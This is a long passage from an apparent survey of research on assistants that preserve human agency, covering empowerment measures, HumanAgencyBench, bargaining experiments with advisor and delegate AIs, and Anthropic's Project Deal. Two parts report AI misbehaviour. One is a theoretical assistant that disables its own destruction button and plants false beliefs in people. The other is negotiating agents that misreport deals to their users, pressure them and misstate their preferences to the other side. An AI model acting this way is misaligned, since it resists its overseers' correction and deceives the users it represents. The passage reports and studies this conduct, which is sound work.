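The example ends after the third token because the program could plausibly continue in several ways from there. Because the probabilities multiply, a long run of fairly safe guesses also ends. If every token had a probability of 0.93, the example would stop after nine tokens.

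Predictability is an imperfect guide to which decisions matter. A variable's name is hard to guess but usually does not affect what the program does. An assistant can easily guess that a list should be sorted in ascending order, but that guess is wrong if the programmer wanted descending order. In such cases the assistant writes what most people would write, so programmers with unusual intentions have to check its work more closely.

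Ellis and colleagues tested Empower with 18 people in a double-blind study. Each participant worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. The baseline was the same language model without the extra training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Measure | Empower | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
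| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Empower's acceptance rate was 31% higher than the baseline's, with 38% fewer suggestions. Participants still ignored more than nine in ten suggestions from either assistant. Because Empower made fewer, each participant accepted about 17 of its suggestions, compared with about 21 of the baseline's. Participants seem to have liked being interrupted less. The figures don't show whether anyone solved a problem faster.

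The preference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but the study had only 18 participants, 14 of whom (78%) shared it. The 61% majority who found Empower's suggestions more relevant could easily be due to chance. The untrained model was also a weak baseline, and one trained to make short suggestions of fixed length might have pleased participants nearly as much.

The study used a threshold of only one in sixteen, which people in a pilot had tended to prefer. That threshold would have included the fourth token in the example above, so the assistant that participants liked made some of the less obvious choices for them.

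In a larger test, another language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems, with the threshold now at about 0.8. The simulated programmer's success rate with Empower was on average 192% higher than with a baseline trained on the same programs without the probability rule. The model that played the programmer had also written the training programs, which could have made its next words unusually easy to predict. However, the baseline had the same advantage, and Empower also outperformed it when a different model played the programmer.

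With Empower, the programmer makes the final choice, since she can reject any suggestion by continuing to type. Ellis and colleagues expect the method could also suit agents that take predictable actions automatically. Such an agent would remove her chance to refuse, and an email sent on a wrong guess is harder to undo than a wrong line of code.

### Counting goals a person can reach

Mutual information measures influence over outcomes without asking whether a person could use that influence to get something she wanted. Heitzig and Potham propose a measure that does. They list many goals a person might have, without estimating which of them she does have. For each goal g, they calculate C(g), the probability that she would reach it if she tried, reduced for delay. Her power is

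power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where ζ, which must be greater than 1, sets how much reliability counts. They recommend ζ = 2. If Joan could reach any of four goals for certain, her power would be log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the same as for four reliable exits. If she had only an even chance of reaching each, it would be log₂(4 × ¼) = 0. Two certain goals give 1 bit, so they are better than four coin tosses, although the probabilities add up to two in both cases.

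The value 2 is chosen so that complete control by chance lies as far below zero as complete control by Joan lies above it. With four goals, for example, Joan's power is 2 bits if she has complete control, and −2 bits if chance alone decides and she reaches each goal with probability ¼.

The calculation also includes a model of people's mistakes. An assistant that maximised the standard measure of empowerment would offer as many options as possible, because that measure assumes the person can use them all. Suppose Joan is tired when she orders dinner, and is five times as likely to pick the dish she wants as any particular other dish. Each other dish added to the menu then lowers her chance of picking the one she wants.

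| Dishes on the menu | Chance that she gets the one she wants | Standard empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| 4 | 63% | 2 bits | 0.64 bits |
| 10 | 36% | 3.3 bits | 0.35 bits |
| 20 | 21% | 4.3 bits | −0.20 bits |

The best menu by their measure has four dishes. This agrees with the earlier finding that short lists help people who choose badly from long ones. But the measure determines only the list's length, and a curator also needs to know roughly what Joan likes in order to draw up a good one.

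Under this measure, an assistant also has a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose Joan gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each extra exchange reduces the value of getting what she wants by 1%. If the assistant obeys at once, her C for each goal is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once, and starts again whenever her answers disagree, C rises to 0.96. Asking for a second confirmation lowers C very slightly. This assistant asks because Joan might have misspoken, whereas the one in the off-switch game asks because it is unsure what she wants.

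These are all predictions from a theoretical paper. Heitzig and Potham plan a second paper with methods for larger problems and call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

### When a person wants fewer options

People often choose to give up options. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, and nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having one. Landing a spacecraft in a game also ends the player's chances to steer it, and when Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered instead of landing.

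Joan's late-night scrolling is a harder case. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, most participants set binding limits on their own screen time. A binding limit removes outcomes, so it can only lower standard empowerment. Heitzig and Potham's measure can handle such limits better because it allows for weakness of will. Suppose that Joan might want either to be asleep by eleven or to watch until midnight, and that the figures show how often she would succeed at each.

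| Limit on the app | Asleep by eleven, if she wants that | Watching until midnight, if she wants that | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0.12 bits |
| One she can override with some effort | 90% | 80% | 0.54 bits |
| Binding | 100% | 0% | 0 bits |

In this invented example, an assistant would favour a limit that Joan can override, which seems sensible if it knows nothing about her. But if she has said that she wants a binding limit, refusing it to protect her options would overrule her deliberate choice. An assistant that never learns goals cannot act on her stated preference.

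### Helping one person at another's expense

Suppose Joan and her neighbour share a tennis court with four free slots this week. If Joan's assistant reserves all four, she can play in any one of them or not at all. That gives her five options, or log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of power, while her neighbour can't play and has 0 bits. If they had two slots each, both would have three options, or 1.58 bits. An assistant that maximised Joan's power alone would take every slot, even if she meant to play only once.

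The experiments described above could not have detected this kind of harm, because the assistant in each one had only one person to help. Myers and colleagues warn that designers need to consider whose empowerment they maximise, and that reversing the objective's sign would produce a tool for weakening a political opponent.

Heitzig and Potham's answer is to combine everyone's power in a way that favours those who have least:

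combined power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power)

The sum runs over people, and a larger ξ gives more protection to the weakest. With ξ = 1, giving Joan all four slots scores −log₂(1/5 + 1) = −0.26, while dividing them equally scores −log₂(1/3 + 1/3) = 0.58. If two people each have 1 bit, no gain for one can make up for the other losing that bit. Gains for several people could make up for it, unless ξ were higher. Choosing ξ is therefore a moral judgement that the designer makes for everyone affected. The formula also requires information about how the assistant's actions affect the neighbour, which a program that sees only Joan's calendar would lack.

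### An objective that nobody can correct

An assistant that maximises empowerment is still an automated optimiser. It optimises an objective that the designer fixed in advance instead of an estimate of the person's preferences, so the objective stays the same when Joan complains. In an assistance game, her complaint would at least change the robot's estimate of what she wants.

The designer also has to decide which goals count. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a goal with many listed variations will carry more weight than one with few. If the list contained fifty kinds of film and one entry for sleep, an assistant would do more to protect Joan's access to films than her sleep. Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, but then the result depends on how finely the designer's model divides up the world.

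The method also doesn't avoid the whole problem of inferring preferences from behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, Heitzig and Potham's assistant doesn't need Joan's reward function, but it does need her planner, because it has to predict what she would do under each goal she might have. Behaviour alone can't identify either the reward function or the planner. Heitzig and Potham warn that an inaccurate model of people could lead to "wishful thinking", in which the assistant calculates that it has given people power that they can't in fact use.

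Some of the behaviour they predict would reduce people's control. In one of their examples, the assistant usually lets a person pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because losing its help for good would leave the person less able to reach her goals. The assistant might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. They consider it unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when total human power rises by their measure, but a person who had tried to get rid of the assistant would probably consider them undesirable.

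Heitzig and Potham, and Du and colleagues, see promise in combining the two approaches. An assistant could start by treating all goals alike, then give more weight to those the person's behaviour or words support. This would let Joan have her binding limit but would also bring back the risk of misreading her. The case for pure empowerment is strongest where the assistant knows very little about the goal and the obstacles are the same whatever the goal, as in the blocked hallway.

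### How chat assistants treat people's agency

Developers have not usually trained general chat assistants to maximise empowerment, but researchers can test whether the assistants behave in ways that leave people in charge. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on six such behaviours. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. Another model marked each reply out of ten, deducting points for each fault. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

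| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, even at the expense of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim that the user hasn't asked about | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
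| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or personal adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial information that is missing | 24.2% |

In one test, a student wanted help working out why a statistic kept falling and asked not to be given the explanation directly. One model asked what the statistic measured, suggested a small experiment, and scored full marks. Another explained the answer and scored zero.

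No developer did well on everything. Anthropic's models had the highest overall support for agency and led on deferring decisions, scoring 59.5% against 17.8% for xAI's. But they did worst at respecting unusual values, scoring 25.1% against 56.2% for Meta's. Newer models weren't consistently better. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. On clarifying questions, twelve older models scored below 10%, while four of the newest, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%. Because scores vary so much between versions, results for models from 2025 are weak evidence of how their successors will perform.

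The marking is reasonably consistent. In a check with 468 people, the marking model's scores matched the average human score better than individual people's scores did. But consistent marking doesn't establish what agency requires. Each test covers only one reply to an invented user, so the results don't show whether months of use make people more or less able to decide for themselves.

Some of the behaviours also conflict with what users want. Ellis and colleagues designed Empower not to interrupt programmers with questions, but the benchmark rewards models for asking questions. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that an experienced user may prefer the model to guess and answer immediately, and they advise developers not to treat the scores as targets. In the tests on important decisions, the user has asked the model to decide, often because of stress. If the model declines, the user still has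 to make a decision that they may have mainly wanted to hand over.

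## Advisor, coach or delegate in a bargaining experiment

A user who asks a chat assistant to make a decision for her can still ignore the answer. In a negotiation, an assistant could also make and accept offers on her behalf, and the outcome would depend on what other people agreed to.

Software for negotiators is older than language models. *A Theoretical Perspective of Negotiation Support Systems* (Lim and Benbasat, 1992) describes such software as several individual decision support systems joined by an electronic communication channel. A more recent example, described in *An Introduction to the Pocket Negotiator* (Jonker, Aydogan and colleagues, 2017), is designed to help users set out their preferences, estimate the other side's, make bids and close the deal. In an experiment reported in *Negotiation Support Systems in Budget Negotiations* (Wolfe and Murthy, 2005), supervisors and subordinates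 negotiated the subordinate's performance budget. When the supervisor's expectations didn't match what the subordinate could do, they reached an impasse significantly more often face to face than when they used a support system. But most of these systems need the user's preferences as numbers, which are difficult to elicit, according to TU Delft's *Pocket Negotiator* project page.

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) told an AI exactly what everything was worth to its user, so they could compare advice with delegation without having to ask how well the AI understood people.

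### A market in coloured chips

Three players each start with ten red, ten blue, ten purple and ten green chips. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everybody. For each player, the computer draws a random value between $0.10 and $1.00 for each of the other three colours, and players know only their own values.

Three players take turns proposing a trade, three times each, so a game has nine turns. A proposal offers some chips of one colour for some chips of another. The other two players privately accept or decline, and if both accept, the computer picks one of them at random. Everyone can see how many chips each player holds and what has happened so far. A player's surplus is the increase in the value of her chips, by her own valuations, and it determines her bonus.

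Suppose Joan offers red chips for blue ones. The values are invented.

| | Value of a red chip | Value of a blue chip | Gain if 1 red is swapped for 1 blue | Gain if 9 red are swapped for 6 blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | $0.20 | $0.80 | +$0.60 | +$3.00 |
| Ben | $0.60 | $0.70 | −$0.10 | +$1.20 |
| Cara | $0.30 | $0.90 | −$0.60 | −$2.70 |

Ben would lose by swapping any number of blue chips for the same number of red ones, because blue chips are worth more to him. If Joan offers nine red for six blue, she gains 6 × 0.80 − 9 × 0.20 = $3.00 and Ben gains 9 × 0.60 − 6 × 0.70 = $1.20. Cara declines, so Ben gets the trade. However, Joan doesn't know Ben's values, and giving away nine chips to get six may look like a bad deal to her.

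To compare groups with different chip values, the researchers calculate the largest total gain possible if everyone knew all the values and nobody ended up worse off. A group's score is its actual gain as a fraction of this maximum. The baseline is 0.537, the average score for groups of people playing without AI in an earlier experiment by many of the same researchers, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

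### Three modes, one model

All the help came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model. It reached players in three ways:

- The **advisor** recommends a move and explains it. The player can send it, change it or ignore it.
- The **coach** waits until the player has drafted a move, then comments on it. The player decides whether to revise.
- The **delegate** chooses a move and makes it. The player can read its reasons but can't veto the move.

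The final sample was 243 people in 81 groups. Each group played three games, one with each mode, in random order. On every turn, players decided privately whether to use the AI or play alone. So even in delegate games, a player handed over only one move at a time and could make the next one herself.

The prompts gave the model its player's exact chip values, everyone's holdings and the history of offers, but not the other players' private values. The advisor and the delegate had a "sole directive" to secure the largest possible surplus by the end of the game. The researchers also instructed them never to propose a trade that would lose their player money, and to avoid very conservative trades such as one chip for one chip. This built a preference for bold offers into the prompts, which did not mention fairness.

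Zhu and colleagues call the agent superhuman because all-agent groups scored 0.595 in simulation, a modest lead over people. If the margins they report are standard errors, the lead is about 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold for significance. A program that Qian and colleagues wrote for the game scored 0.73 with four colours, so the delegate was far from the best possible player.

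### Higher surplus with the delegate, more votes for the advisor

After the games, participants said which mode they would choose if they played again.

| Mode | Group score compared with people alone | p-value | p-value after correction | Would choose it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | +0.084 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 19% |
| Coach | +0.026 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 15% |
| Advisor | +0.006 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 44% |
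| None | – | – | – | 21% |

Groups with the delegate gained about 16% more than groups without AI. If the delegate had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time in a single comparison. Because the researchers tested three modes, a chance difference was more likely to appear in at least one of them, and correcting for this raises the figure to 10%. The evidence that delegation beats unaided play is therefore suggestive, and there is almost no evidence that the advisor helped.

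The comparison with unaided play has other weaknesses. The baseline groups came from an earlier study. Zhu and colleagues describe the payment as identical, with a base of $10, but Qian and colleagues report a base of $4 plus the surplus from one of two games. The baseline groups also played only two games. In the newer experiment, groups averaged 0.556 in their first game and 0.611 in their third. That rise could be chance (p = 0.096), but if it reflects practice, the comparison favours all three modes over the baseline.

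Practice cannot easily explain the difference between the modes, because the researchers balanced the order in which groups played them. The same people scored 0.078 higher with the delegate than with the advisor, and this comparison doesn't depend on the baseline.

Some of the delegate's lead may come from the slow model and the short time limit. The model took about 10.5 seconds to respond, and players had 60 seconds to make an offer. The delegate's move then went through automatically, but someone using the coach had to draft an offer, wait, read the comments and revise, which took 35 to 40 seconds in all. The researchers think the delay may have pushed players towards quick moves of their own. A faster advisor might therefore have done better.

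The result also doesn't show that people should have handed over every move. In delegate games, players used the AI for 49% of their offers and 26% of their responses, and these mixed groups scored about 0.62, slightly more than the simulated groups of agents. The comparison is rough because the chip values may have differed, but people don't seem to have lowered the score by making about half the offers themselves.

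### Did people edit out the best trades?

Zhu and colleagues propose that the delegate did better because nobody could weaken its offers. On their account, it proposed large, uneven trades that benefited both sides, like Joan's nine red chips for six blue. When people used the advisor or coach, they made such offers smaller or ignored them, which moved trading back towards what people do without AI.

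Some of the figures support this. AI-assisted offers averaged about 12 or 13 chips, compared with about 10 when people played alone. Players who asked the advisor for an offer changed its suggestion 29% of the time, and they reduced it more often than they increased it. The coach had even less influence. Only 30% of the people who consulted it about an offer then changed the offer, and players kept their original decision to accept or decline 96% of the time.

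The totals for each mode fit the explanation less well.

| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades completed, out of 729 offers | 324 | 372 | 352 |
| Average number of chips in a trade | 11.7 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| Average joint gain per trade | $2.94 | $2.82 | $3.20 |
| Average joint gain when a player made the offer without AI | $2.68 | $2.75 | $3.11 |

Trades were slightly larger in advisor games than in delegate games, and when players edited the advisor's offers, they removed only about half a chip on average, so shrinking the AI's offers does not seem to have been the main problem. Advisor groups completed fewer trades, which accounts for about half of the delegate groups' lead in total gain.

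The last row is even harder to explain by editing, because it covers offers made without the AI. If the averages include every completed trade of this kind, AI-assisted offers must have been worth about $3.30 with the delegate and $3.18 with the advisor. Most of the difference in value per trade would then come from the offers people made on their own.

People may have made better offers of their own in delegate games because they copied the delegate's offers, or because they handed the delegate their least promising turns. The experiment did not randomize which turns players used the AI on, so the data can't separate these explanations.

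The same problem affects the apparent benefit to people who didn't use the delegate. The researchers counted players as non-users if they made every offer in a game without using AI. In delegate games, non-users had an individual score of 0.218, compared with 0.179 for people in the baseline and 0.201 for the delegate's users. In an exploratory calculation, about half of the delegate's total benefit went to non-users. The researchers suggest this happened because the delegate's offers were generous to whoever accepted them, so it acted as a "market maker" and improved the trades available to everyone.

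The gain to non-users is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054), and the p-value rises to 0.16 after correction. The latest version of *Choose Your Agent* also notes that good bargainers may have chosen to play without the delegate. In advisor games, non-users scored 0.162, slightly below the baseline, even though players completed about as many valuable AI-assisted trades. This suggests that good AI offers alone are not enough to help non-users. A player's surplus also did not rise significantly when the other two players used AI for more of their offers.

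Players also didn't know when an opponent was using AI. They may have trusted a bold offer because they thought a person had made it. The researchers warn that the benefit to others could disappear if people knew and became suspicious.

### Why people might prefer the advisor

Participants who preferred the advisor often said that it helped them play well, and many also valued staying in control. One wrote that the advisor helped when the strategy became less obvious and that they still had "full control". Those who preferred the delegate mostly mentioned ease, and one was happy for "someone else" to decide. Those who wanted no AI at all mostly wrote about control and trust, though they had reported the lowest confidence before the games.

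Zhu and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between what people prefer and what performs best. They think the most likely explanation is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better. People are more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its output, and the advisor allowed that. But the instructions deliberately didn't tell participants how well the AI played, and each person had only one game to judge each mode. Participants who didn't know whether the AI was competent had good reason to check its moves. People who had trusted AI more beforehand used it more in every mode.

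Keeping control also cost participants little. By the trade figures above, players gained about $3.92 each in an average advisor game and $4.64 in an average delegate game. If that difference is real, a participant who preferred the advisor gave up roughly 70 cents a game, when total pay was about $14.50. Giving up that much to make one's own decisions is not obviously a mistake.

Even the 70 cents may overstate what an individual would lose, because it compares games in which all three players had the delegate with games in which all three had the advisor. If part of the benefit comes from other people's delegates, Joan could keep her advisor and still receive their generous offers. The researchers call this a social dilemma, in which each person's wish for control leaves the group with less. The survey asked people which mode they would like for themselves, not which they would want the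 whole group to use.

### What the agent already knew

The experiment is limited as evidence about unobserved preferences mainly because the experimenters assigned the preferences. They paid players according to the chip values and gave the AI the same values, so the delegate started with a correct reward function, or at least the part of it that determined the players' bonuses.

A veto is most useful when an assistant has misunderstood what someone wants. Suppose Joan's delegate believes that a blue chip is worth $0.80 to her when it is really worth $0.25. Its offer of nine red chips for six blue would then lose her $0.30 instead of gaining $3.00. With an advisor, she could notice the mistake and stop the offer. The agent in the experiment had no chance to make this kind of mistake, so players had the burden of reviewing its offers without the main benefit of a veto.

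The result is good evidence, within its statistical limits, of how much delegation can gain when preferences are known. In De Peuter and Kaski's inventory simulation, automation likewise earned the most when it had the true reward function, but it earned less than advice when it had to infer one. Outside the laboratory, an agent usually has to find out what things are worth to its user before it can bargain, as Claude agents did when they traded employees' belongings.

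### Fairness that surplus leaves out

Players might also care about something other than their chips. Qian and colleagues compared 216 people with language models and the specially written program, which estimates the other players' values from what they accept and reject. Each group contained only one kind of player. The table shows the results for the four-colour game.

| Players | Group score | Chips given for each chip requested (median, accepted offers) | Average gain to the proposer from an accepted offer |
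|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 1.0 | $1.33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 1.6 | $0.37 |
| Specially written program | 0.73 | 0.9 | $3.54 |

GPT-4o matched people on group score but bargained very differently. It typically offered more chips than it asked for, and other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted. People tended to propose even swaps. The program kept more for itself, and other players often rejected its offers.

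People proposed even swaps although they were anonymous and had no reputation to protect. In a survey afterwards, 112 answers described maximising profit, but 56 described a collaborative approach, and some participants said they had tried to be fair. If Joan would rather make a fair trade than a slightly more profitable one, her choice appears as a loss in the surplus measure, and a delegate told to maximise surplus would override it.

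Participants may instead have used even swaps as a simple rule to avoid difficult sums. That would fit with their reporting about the same mental effort with four colours as with two. A delegate that replaced a participant's even swap could be overriding a preference or correcting a mistake, as with Joan's refusal to consider distant sights. The chip values can't distinguish the two, because they don't measure how much the participant cares about fairness.

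The latest version of *Choose Your Agent* leans towards the first explanation, suggesting that people edit an AI's offers partly to show they can be trusted. This could matter more than short-term surplus when people have to keep working together. The hypothesis concerns settings unlike the game, in which players could exchange only offers. Qian and colleagues recommend judging a negotiating agent by how it bargains and whether this reflects its user's intentions and attitude to risk, as well as the surplus it earns. Neither study measured how fairly the gains were divided when some players used AI, although the higher scores of non-users suggest that the delegate did not exploit them.

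### Limits instead of approval

Zhu and colleagues suggest a "veto window" to give people more control over a delegate without making them approve every move. The agent would announce a trade and carry it out after, say, 15 seconds unless the user stopped it. If people felt they had to check every trade, the window would take as much attention as an advisor does. It would also let users cancel the bold offers that the researchers credit for the delegate's success.

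The researchers also propose that users set limits in advance, which ordinary software would enforce before any offer went out. Joan could require a minimum gain from each trade, cap the number of chips, or forbid the agent to offer a particular colour. Nobody has tested either idea in the game. The minimum gain would protect Joan only if the software had her valuations right, since otherwise it would approve the losing trade above. A cap or a ban doesn't require valuations, so she could use one to protect something she couldn't assign a value to.

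## Claude agents trading employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents traded people's real belongings with only a short interview to tell them what those people wanted. The agents in the chip market, by contrast, knew exactly what each chip was worth to the people they represented. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the experiment for a week in December 2025 with 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office. Each had $100 to spend and afterwards received a gift card for $100 plus their earnings, minus their spending.

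The experiment had five steps:

1. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate.
2. The researchers used the answers to write instructions for that person's agent.
3. The agents traded in a channel on Slack, the office messaging system. Software gave them turns in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal.
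4. The volunteers answered a survey about the results.
5. They met and exchanged the goods.

This was strict delegation. People could set limits in the interview, but once trading began they could not approve a deal, answer a question or take back their authority. Anthropic says in a footnote that it doesn't think agents should be deployed this way in the real world.

The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. They haggled in ordinary language, with no fixed protocol. Participants' fairness ratings averaged about 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service.

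These results show that agents can run a small market without supervision, but they are weaker evidence that people got what they wanted. An average of 4 could come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. The participants were volunteers from the developer's own staff, trading with colleagues and spending money they had been given, so other people might be less willing to pay. The number of deals also doesn't measure how well agents represent people. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a small model trained to haggle over prices was tested on arranging meetings. It scheduled a meeting in 92% of games, but in 63% its user got no value. After further training, it scheduled a meeting in only 74% of games, but the share of outcomes with no value for the user fell to 35%.

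In Project Deal, Claude bought one participant a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny how accurately Claude had matched his preferences, but conceded that a person probably wouldn't have bought the same board twice. Claude was right about his taste but didn't know he already had the board. A second board is worth much less than a first, so an agent needs to know what someone owns as well as what they like. If Claude had shown him the listing first, he could have quickly refused.

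### When a question is worth its cost

As with Joan's six o'clock flight, the agent should check with its user when the answer is likely to be worth more than the interruption. Suppose the snowboard costs $60 and is a good buy for someone without one, but worth nothing to someone who already has one. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that its user has a snowboard, asking first would save him $60 one time in ten, so the question is worth $6 on average.

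The median price in Project Deal was $12, and at that price the same risk would make a question worth only $1.20. For purchases that small, an occasional mistake may be less trouble than constant questions. But an agent that never considers that he might already own a board has no reason to ask, even if the board is expensive.

An agent often has several offers to consider and doesn't know which ones the other side would accept. Baarslag and Gerding, in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, work out which questions it should then ask and when it should stop. The value of proposing an offer is

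p × U + (1 − p) × α

where U is what the offer is worth to the user, p is the chance that the other side accepts it, and α is what the agent expects to get if the other side refuses. The agent is unsure of U, so it gives each offer an index, z, which solves

E[max(value of proposing − z, 0)] = cost of asking

An offer's index, z, is the value the agent's best known option would need to have for the expected gain from asking about the offer to equal the cost of asking. The agent asks about the offer with the highest index first and stops when its best known option is worth more than every remaining index. The economist Martin Weitzman proved that this rule is optimal for opening boxes with unknown contents, and Baarslag and Gerding show that the negotiator's problem has the same structure.

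In one example, an agent is buying software for Alice and the negotiation is nearly over. Ending without a deal is worth 0.2 to her, and each question lowers her payoff by 0.2. All values within a range are equally likely.

| Offer | Value to Alice | Chance that the supplier accepts | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0 to 1 | 100% | 0.37 |
| Safe | 0.4 to 0.6 | 100% | 0.30 |
| Ambitious | 0.8 to 0.9 | 50% | 0.325 |

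For the risky offer, the left-hand side of the equation is (1 − z)²/2, which equals 0.2 when z is about 0.37. The safe offer is worth 0.5 on average, and subtracting the cost of the question gives 0.30. Proposing the ambitious offer yields 0.85 or 0.2 with equal probability, which averages 0.525, so its index is 0.325.

The agent asks about the risky offer first. That offer is worth no more on average than the safe one, but Alice might value it at 0.9, and then the agent could stop. If her answer is above 0.325, the agent accepts the risky offer. Otherwise it asks about the ambitious offer and proposes that.

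After subtracting the cost of the questions, this plan yields about 0.35 on average. The agent could have got 0.5 by accepting the safe offer without asking, or an average of 0.525 by proposing the risky one. Baarslag and Gerding don't allow either, because they require Alice to value an offer before the agent can propose or accept it. This gives her a say in every deal and ensures that she never gets one that is worse for her than no deal. In this example, neither offer could be worse than no deal, and the requirement lowers her average result by about a third. Without it, asking about the risky offer would be worthwhile only if a question cost less than about 0.11.

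Baarslag and Gerding tested the rule in 200 simulated negotiations, each with ten possible agreements. Across a wide range of penalties for asking questions, it did significantly better than asking at random, asking about everything, or asking about the offers with the highest expected value. But the simulated users always gave exact answers, and the agent's initial beliefs about them were accurate. Slovic's experiments suggest that a real person's answer would depend partly on the wording of the question. The problem has since become a standard test. According to *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League*, the league's 2020 contest gave each agent a partial ranking of outcomes and penalised it for further questions.

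### Staying involved in the negotiation

In Project Deal, nobody negotiated for themselves or approved their agent's deals, so the experiment can't show what people gained or lost by leaving the deals to their agents. Zhu and colleagues compared advice with delegation, but only with assigned preferences.

In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with simulated users, across seven bargaining games and eight models. Some agents received a written description of the user's preferences and negotiated alone. Others had to learn the preferences from a user played by a language model. They could consult this user at any point and needed its consent to close a deal. In two further versions, the user gave only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you", either throughout or only after a proper opening conversation.

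| User's involvement | Payout compared with no user | Runs in which the agent misled or pressured its own user |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral replies only | −0.3% | 8.6% |
| Opening conversation, then neutral replies | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Full involvement | +13.7% | 14.3% |

The opening conversation, which resembles Project Deal's interview, produced about half of the gain from full involvement. The agents that worked alone already had the preferences in writing, so the gain doesn't seem to come from knowing more about the user. Agents with a fully involved user held out longer, making 5.0 offers on average instead of 2.9. Their payouts rose most in games about a single price or dividing a sum of money, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In the two games where players divided several kinds of goods and could both gain by trading, the user's involvement made no significant difference.

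Approval also protects a user less if the agent misreports the negotiation. The simulated users couldn't see the messages between the agents. In about 13% of runs, the agent told its user something inconsistent with those messages or left out an important alternative. One agent pressed its user to accept a deal by claiming the seller wouldn't lower the price, which the seller had never said. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker of the two models in Project Deal, misreported in 46% of its runs, compared with 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra. If Project Deal had asked people to approve each trade, some of those with Haiku agents might have relied on false information when approving.

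Agents with a user also misrepresented that user to the other side, presenting a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17% of runs, compared with 3% for agents working alone. One agent called a figure "non-negotiable" after its user had described it as a target, not a hard minimum. Pan and colleagues found almost no relation between misleading behaviour and payouts, so a company that monitored only the deals would miss it. A language model identified the misconduct, and the users were simulated. Real users might ask more questions or notice more.

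### Stronger and weaker agents

Anthropic also compared models in Project Deal and kept the comparison secret until the end. It ran the market four times in parallel, and people exchanged goods based on only one run. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the remaining two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Haiku.

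People with Opus agents completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. Opus also got better prices for the same items, earning $2.68 more on average as a seller and paying $2.45 less as a buyer. One person sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Adding the two average effects gives the expected price for each pairing of seller and buyer agents.

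| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Price compared with a deal between two Haiku agents |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | Haiku | +$2.68 |
| Haiku | Opus | −$2.45 |
| Opus | Opus | +$0.23 |

If everyone had the stronger agent, prices would hardly change. Its price advantage comes at the other party's expense, so people may have to pay for a better agent just to avoid losing to those who have one. Anthropic acknowledges that the estimates could be too high, because the deals that took place weren't random and Opus may have found better opportunities.

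In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had older models haggle over real products such as phones and cars, and they too found large differences between models. According to Stanford HAI's news article about the research, *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than in evenly matched negotiations, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit.

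However, a stronger model doesn't always win a larger share of the surplus. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts in which the buyer knew more than the seller about demand. In a test of OpenAI's models alone, a buyer using the stronger model got a larger share. But when the companies' best models faced one another, Alibaba's highly capable Qwen model did worst as a seller, keeping only 27% of the surplus. Project Deal compared two models from one developer, so its result may not predict what happens when people choose agents from different companies.

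### What satisfaction ratings can miss

Participants' ratings hardly reflected the difference in prices. Deals made by Opus agents scored 4.05 for fairness and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction was 0.22 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, which could easily be chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the results of their Opus run higher. If neither model had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would occur about 35% of the time.

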